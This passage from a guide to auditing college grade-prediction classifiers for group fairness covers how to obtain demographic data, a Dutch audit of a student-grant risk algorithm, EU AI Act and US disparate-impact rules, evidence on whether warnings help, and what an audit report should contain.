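Some institutions have no record of race, disability or family background. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three ways to get this data. Asking people is usually the most accurate and gives them some control, but many won't answer. Having someone else assign the categories gives complete but less accurate data, and it costs too much for large datasets. Statistical inference, such as guessing ethnicity from a surname, is cheap and common but is the most error-prone when used alone. People may also be angry to learn that an institution has inferred these details about them.

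Wrong guesses about which group students belong to usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true positive rate is 60% in one group and 80% in another group of the same size, and the guess is wrong for a fifth of the successful students in each. The auditor would measure 64% and 76%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. This assumes that the wrong guesses are random. If the method mostly misclassifies students whose families have been in the country longest, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

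An auditor can instead look, without using group records, for any set of students whom the system treats unusually, and then find out who they are.

### The Dutch audit of grant checks

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tested this approach on a system run by DUO, the Dutch government's education agency. From 2012 to 2023, the system estimated the risk that a student had wrongly claimed the grant for living away from home, rather than predicting grades. A high score could lead to an investigation, so being flagged was a harm in this case.

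The algorithm was a simple set of rules that gave each student a score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. The researchers audited the records of more than 250,000 students from 2014 and 2019. For 2014, they excluded students whose risk level was unknown and searched for clusters among the remaining 214,599.

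1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the chosen outcome varies most, in this case whether the algorithm rated a student high-risk.
3. Split that cluster into two sets of students with similar characteristics.
4. Repeat until further splits would make the clusters too small.
5. Test the differences between clusters on the 20% of students held back from the search, with a correction for multiple tests.

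Step 5 matters because a program that searches for unusual clusters will usually find some, even in random data.

The search found three clusters. The researchers then used aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to estimate how many students in each had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
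|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. This agrees with an earlier audit that did use migration data, after which the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

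This was an easy test for the method, though. The search used the same three characteristics as the algorithm, so it was bound to find groups that the rules treated differently. The link between those groups and migration background came from the national statistics. Without them, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which was already clear from the rules. Even in the third cluster, an estimated 59% of students had a Dutch or European background, so cluster membership can't replace a record of migration background.

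The audit also measured only how often students were rated high-risk, not how often the rating was wrong. The agency had reviewed just 3,179 students, so for most students nobody knew whether the grant was justified. A college auditing grade predictions eventually has everyone's grades, so it can search for clusters with high error rates instead.

Clustering can miss harm to a group spread evenly across the clusters, and it can flag students whose grades are merely hard to predict. The researchers say the method can't establish discrimination without human judgment. The smallest cluster size they considered was 5,000 students, far more than most colleges could have in a whole test set. For a college, the method is probably most useful for deciding whom to survey next.

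### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems that decide admission or assign students to courses and institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess which level of education suits a student, or detect cheating in tests. Grade prediction is not on this list, so a classifier's status depends on its intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples that help classify most of the uses discussed so far.

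| Use of the prediction | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Placing students in an honours section or a course level | High-risk |
| Contributing to a student's final grade | High-risk |
| Assigning flagged students to a compulsory remedial course | Probably high-risk |
| Giving advisors a list of students to offer tutoring | Probably not high-risk |

The last row is the least certain. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, learning analytics platforms that track students' progress and inform teachers are not high-risk, because they generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. A tutoring list seems closest to these platforms, but a classifier that recommends placements and levels of support for students with special educational needs is high-risk. The boundary could change before the guidelines are final.

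Having an advisor approve each decision doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, which means processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Predicting a student's grade from her records is almost certainly profiling.

The provider's stated purpose normally determines whether a system is high-risk. But if a college buys a monitoring dashboard and uses its scores to place students in courses, the college may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, then requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system,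 so colleges should look for that clause before they sign.

The duties for high-risk systems in education start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. The original date was 2 August 2026. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, also mentions a grace period for some systems, so a college with an older product should check whether the product qualifies.

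The amendment matters more immediately for access to group records. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers, such as colleges, and to systems that aren't high-risk. It is a permission and not a duty, and it applies only if the data are strictly necessary and the college meets all of these conditions:

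- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The college limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the college documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The college deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier.
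- Its records explain why the use was strictly necessary.

The ban on sharing could make it hard to send ethnicity records to an outside auditor or back to the vendor, so the safest plan is to do the calculations inside the college. A college that deletes individual records to comply with the deletion rule should keep the counts for each group so that it can compare them with next year's results.

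### The US position on disparate impact

Disparate impact, the legal idea closest to a gap in error rates, occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In US education, the main statute on race is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone, so enforcement has depended on federal agencies.

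An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, and a college should check their current text. Unequal error rates therefore carry less federal legal risk than they did a few years ago. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and state law may go further.

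### Whether the warnings help anyone

A classifier can have equal error rates across student groups and still not help students. To find out whether its warnings help, researchers need to compare students who received one with similar students who didn't.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate how the dropout warning system in Wisconsin's public schools affected graduation. The method compares students whose risk scores fall just above a cutoff with those just below it. These groups are nearly alike apart from the warning, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the warning. The researchers estimated a single-digit percentage gain in graduation rates, but could not rule out zero gain. The result applies mainly to students near the cutoff, not to those at the highest risk. As Schechtman and colleagues point out, the data also didn't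 include what schools did after a warning, so the study can't show whether support was ineffective or never given.

According to McConvey and colleagues, the Wisconsin study also found that models based on students' communities worked as well as models based on individual records, without using race or gender. If that holds elsewhere, a state could give extra money to whole schools, and there would be fewer individual predictions to audit.

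The evidence from Georgia State is more encouraging. Its trial assigned 520 students who entered in 2016 to intensive advising and 517 to standard advising. The intensive programme combined risk alerts, regular reviews of each student's degree plan, and meetings with specially trained advisors. After four years, its students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher, and they had earned an average of six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

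These results are for the whole programme, so they can't show how much the alerts contributed. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant positive effects, so a college that buys similar software shouldn't expect the same gain.

Schechtman and colleagues used the trial's records to study what advisors added. Five advisors, with no more than three working at a time, held 5,269 meetings, or about ten per student over four years. After each meeting, they chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as telling a student to correct a schedule or see an instructor. Five of the 20 were related to later grades or persistence among students who would look the same to an algorithm. The researchers estimate that advisors plausibly used knowledge unavailable to an algorithm in about two-thirds of their interventions. In 1,888 written comments, advisors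 described considering students' money problems, personal circumstances and engagement.

As the researchers acknowledge, the statistical test doesn't prove that advisors choose students well. An intervention would also be related to later grades if advisors chose students at random and the intervention worked. Proving that they choose well would take another experiment.

If advisors do use this much discretion, two groups with identical error rates could still get very different help. Advisors might spend longer with students who answer emails, or recommend tutoring to one group and an easier course to another. An auditor should therefore record how many flagged students in each group were contacted, how many came to a meeting, and what help staff offered them.

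### How support changes the next audit

Successful support makes a correct prediction look wrong. The system flags a student, an advisor helps her, she earns an above-average grade, and the audit counts her as a false negative.

In this invented example, the classifier treats two identical groups of 200 students the same way. It flags 100 students in each group, 70 of whom would end below average without help. Advisors support all the flagged students in group A but no one in group B. As a result, 20 of the 70 students in group A earn above-average grades.

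| | Group A, supported | Group B, not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ended below average | 50 | 70 |
| Flagged, did well | 50 | 30 |
| Not flagged, did well | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged, ended below average | 20 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 80/130 = 62% | 80/110 = 73% |
| False positive rate | 20/70 = 29% | 20/90 = 22% |
| Precision | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

The classifier now appears to be less accurate for group A on both error rates, although group A received the support. Precision hasn't changed, because it depends only on students who weren't flagged and so got no support. If precision is equal across groups but error rates have moved apart since staff began using the system, support may therefore be the reason.

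If support for flagged students raises group A's grades, a model retrained on those grades would tend to stop flagging similar students, and the group would lose that support. If the label is based on the course median, helping some students can also raise the median and push others below it.

McConvey and colleagues had no records of which Ontario students had received help, so they could not separate the effect of that help from students' own progress. A college can avoid this problem in several ways.

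- **Run the classifier silently for a term before staff see its predictions.** The grades from that term are free of its influence, though the college's existing support will still have affected them. This works only for a new system or a new version.
- **Log every contact, meeting and referral.** The auditor can then calculate error rates separately for students whom staff did not reach. Those students aren't typical, however, because some of them ignored the offer.
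- **Use a lottery when advisors can't see everyone.** Suppose a system flags 200 students and advisors have time for 150. They could see the 100 with the lowest scores, then draw the other 50 at random from the remaining 100. Comparing the 50 who won with the 50 who lost would show whether the support works.

I think the lottery is the best of these, and it denies nobody a place that advisors could have offered. But with 50 students on each side, a difference of about 20 points would be barely distinguishable from chance, so the college would need to pool several years of lotteries before comparing the effect across groups.

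### What the audit report should contain

The report should begin with a result that a dean or a student can understand. In the worked example, where the system is used to direct support, that result could be "The system failed to flag 53 of every 100 non-URM students who went on to earn below-average grades, and 25 of every 100 such URM students." The interval for the gap should come next, followed by these items.

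1. The product, its version, the dates of the predictions, the threshold, and what staff do when the system flags a student.
2. The decisions the auditor made before seeing any results, including the label, the groups and the tolerable gap, with the date of each and any later changes.
3. The confusion matrix for each group, with the groups that were too small to assess.
4. What the auditor could not examine, such as the vendor's training data, and any checks left out as a result.
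5. The source of the group records. If anyone inferred them, the report should say how and estimate the error.
6. How many flagged students in each group staff contacted and met, and how support may have changed the outcomes.
7. What the college will do about each gap, who is responsible, and by what date.
8. How a student can find out about a flag and challenge it.

If the college decides to do nothing about a gap, the report should give the reason, so that next year's auditor can check whether it still applies.

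### When to repeat the audit

The college should repeat the full audit at least once a year, after the final grades arrive. In the first weeks of every term, it can also compare the share of students flagged in each group, since this doesn't require grades. A sudden change in these shares may mean that the vendor has altered the model or that a data feed has broken.

Some changes call for a new audit straight away:

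- The vendor updates the model, or the college moves the threshold.
- Staff start using the scores for a new purpose, such as course placement.
- Instructors change how they grade, or a course is redesigned.
- The support programme grows, shrinks or begins favouring certain students.
- The mix of students changes. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew six-fold between 2009 and 2019, and then a federal visa cap arrived in 2024, so a model trained on those years could soon be scoring a very different student body.

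Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm, and a small group's rates will vary widely from year to year. For small groups, the auditor should combine each year's counts with those from earlier years, as long as the model, the threshold and the support have stayed the same.
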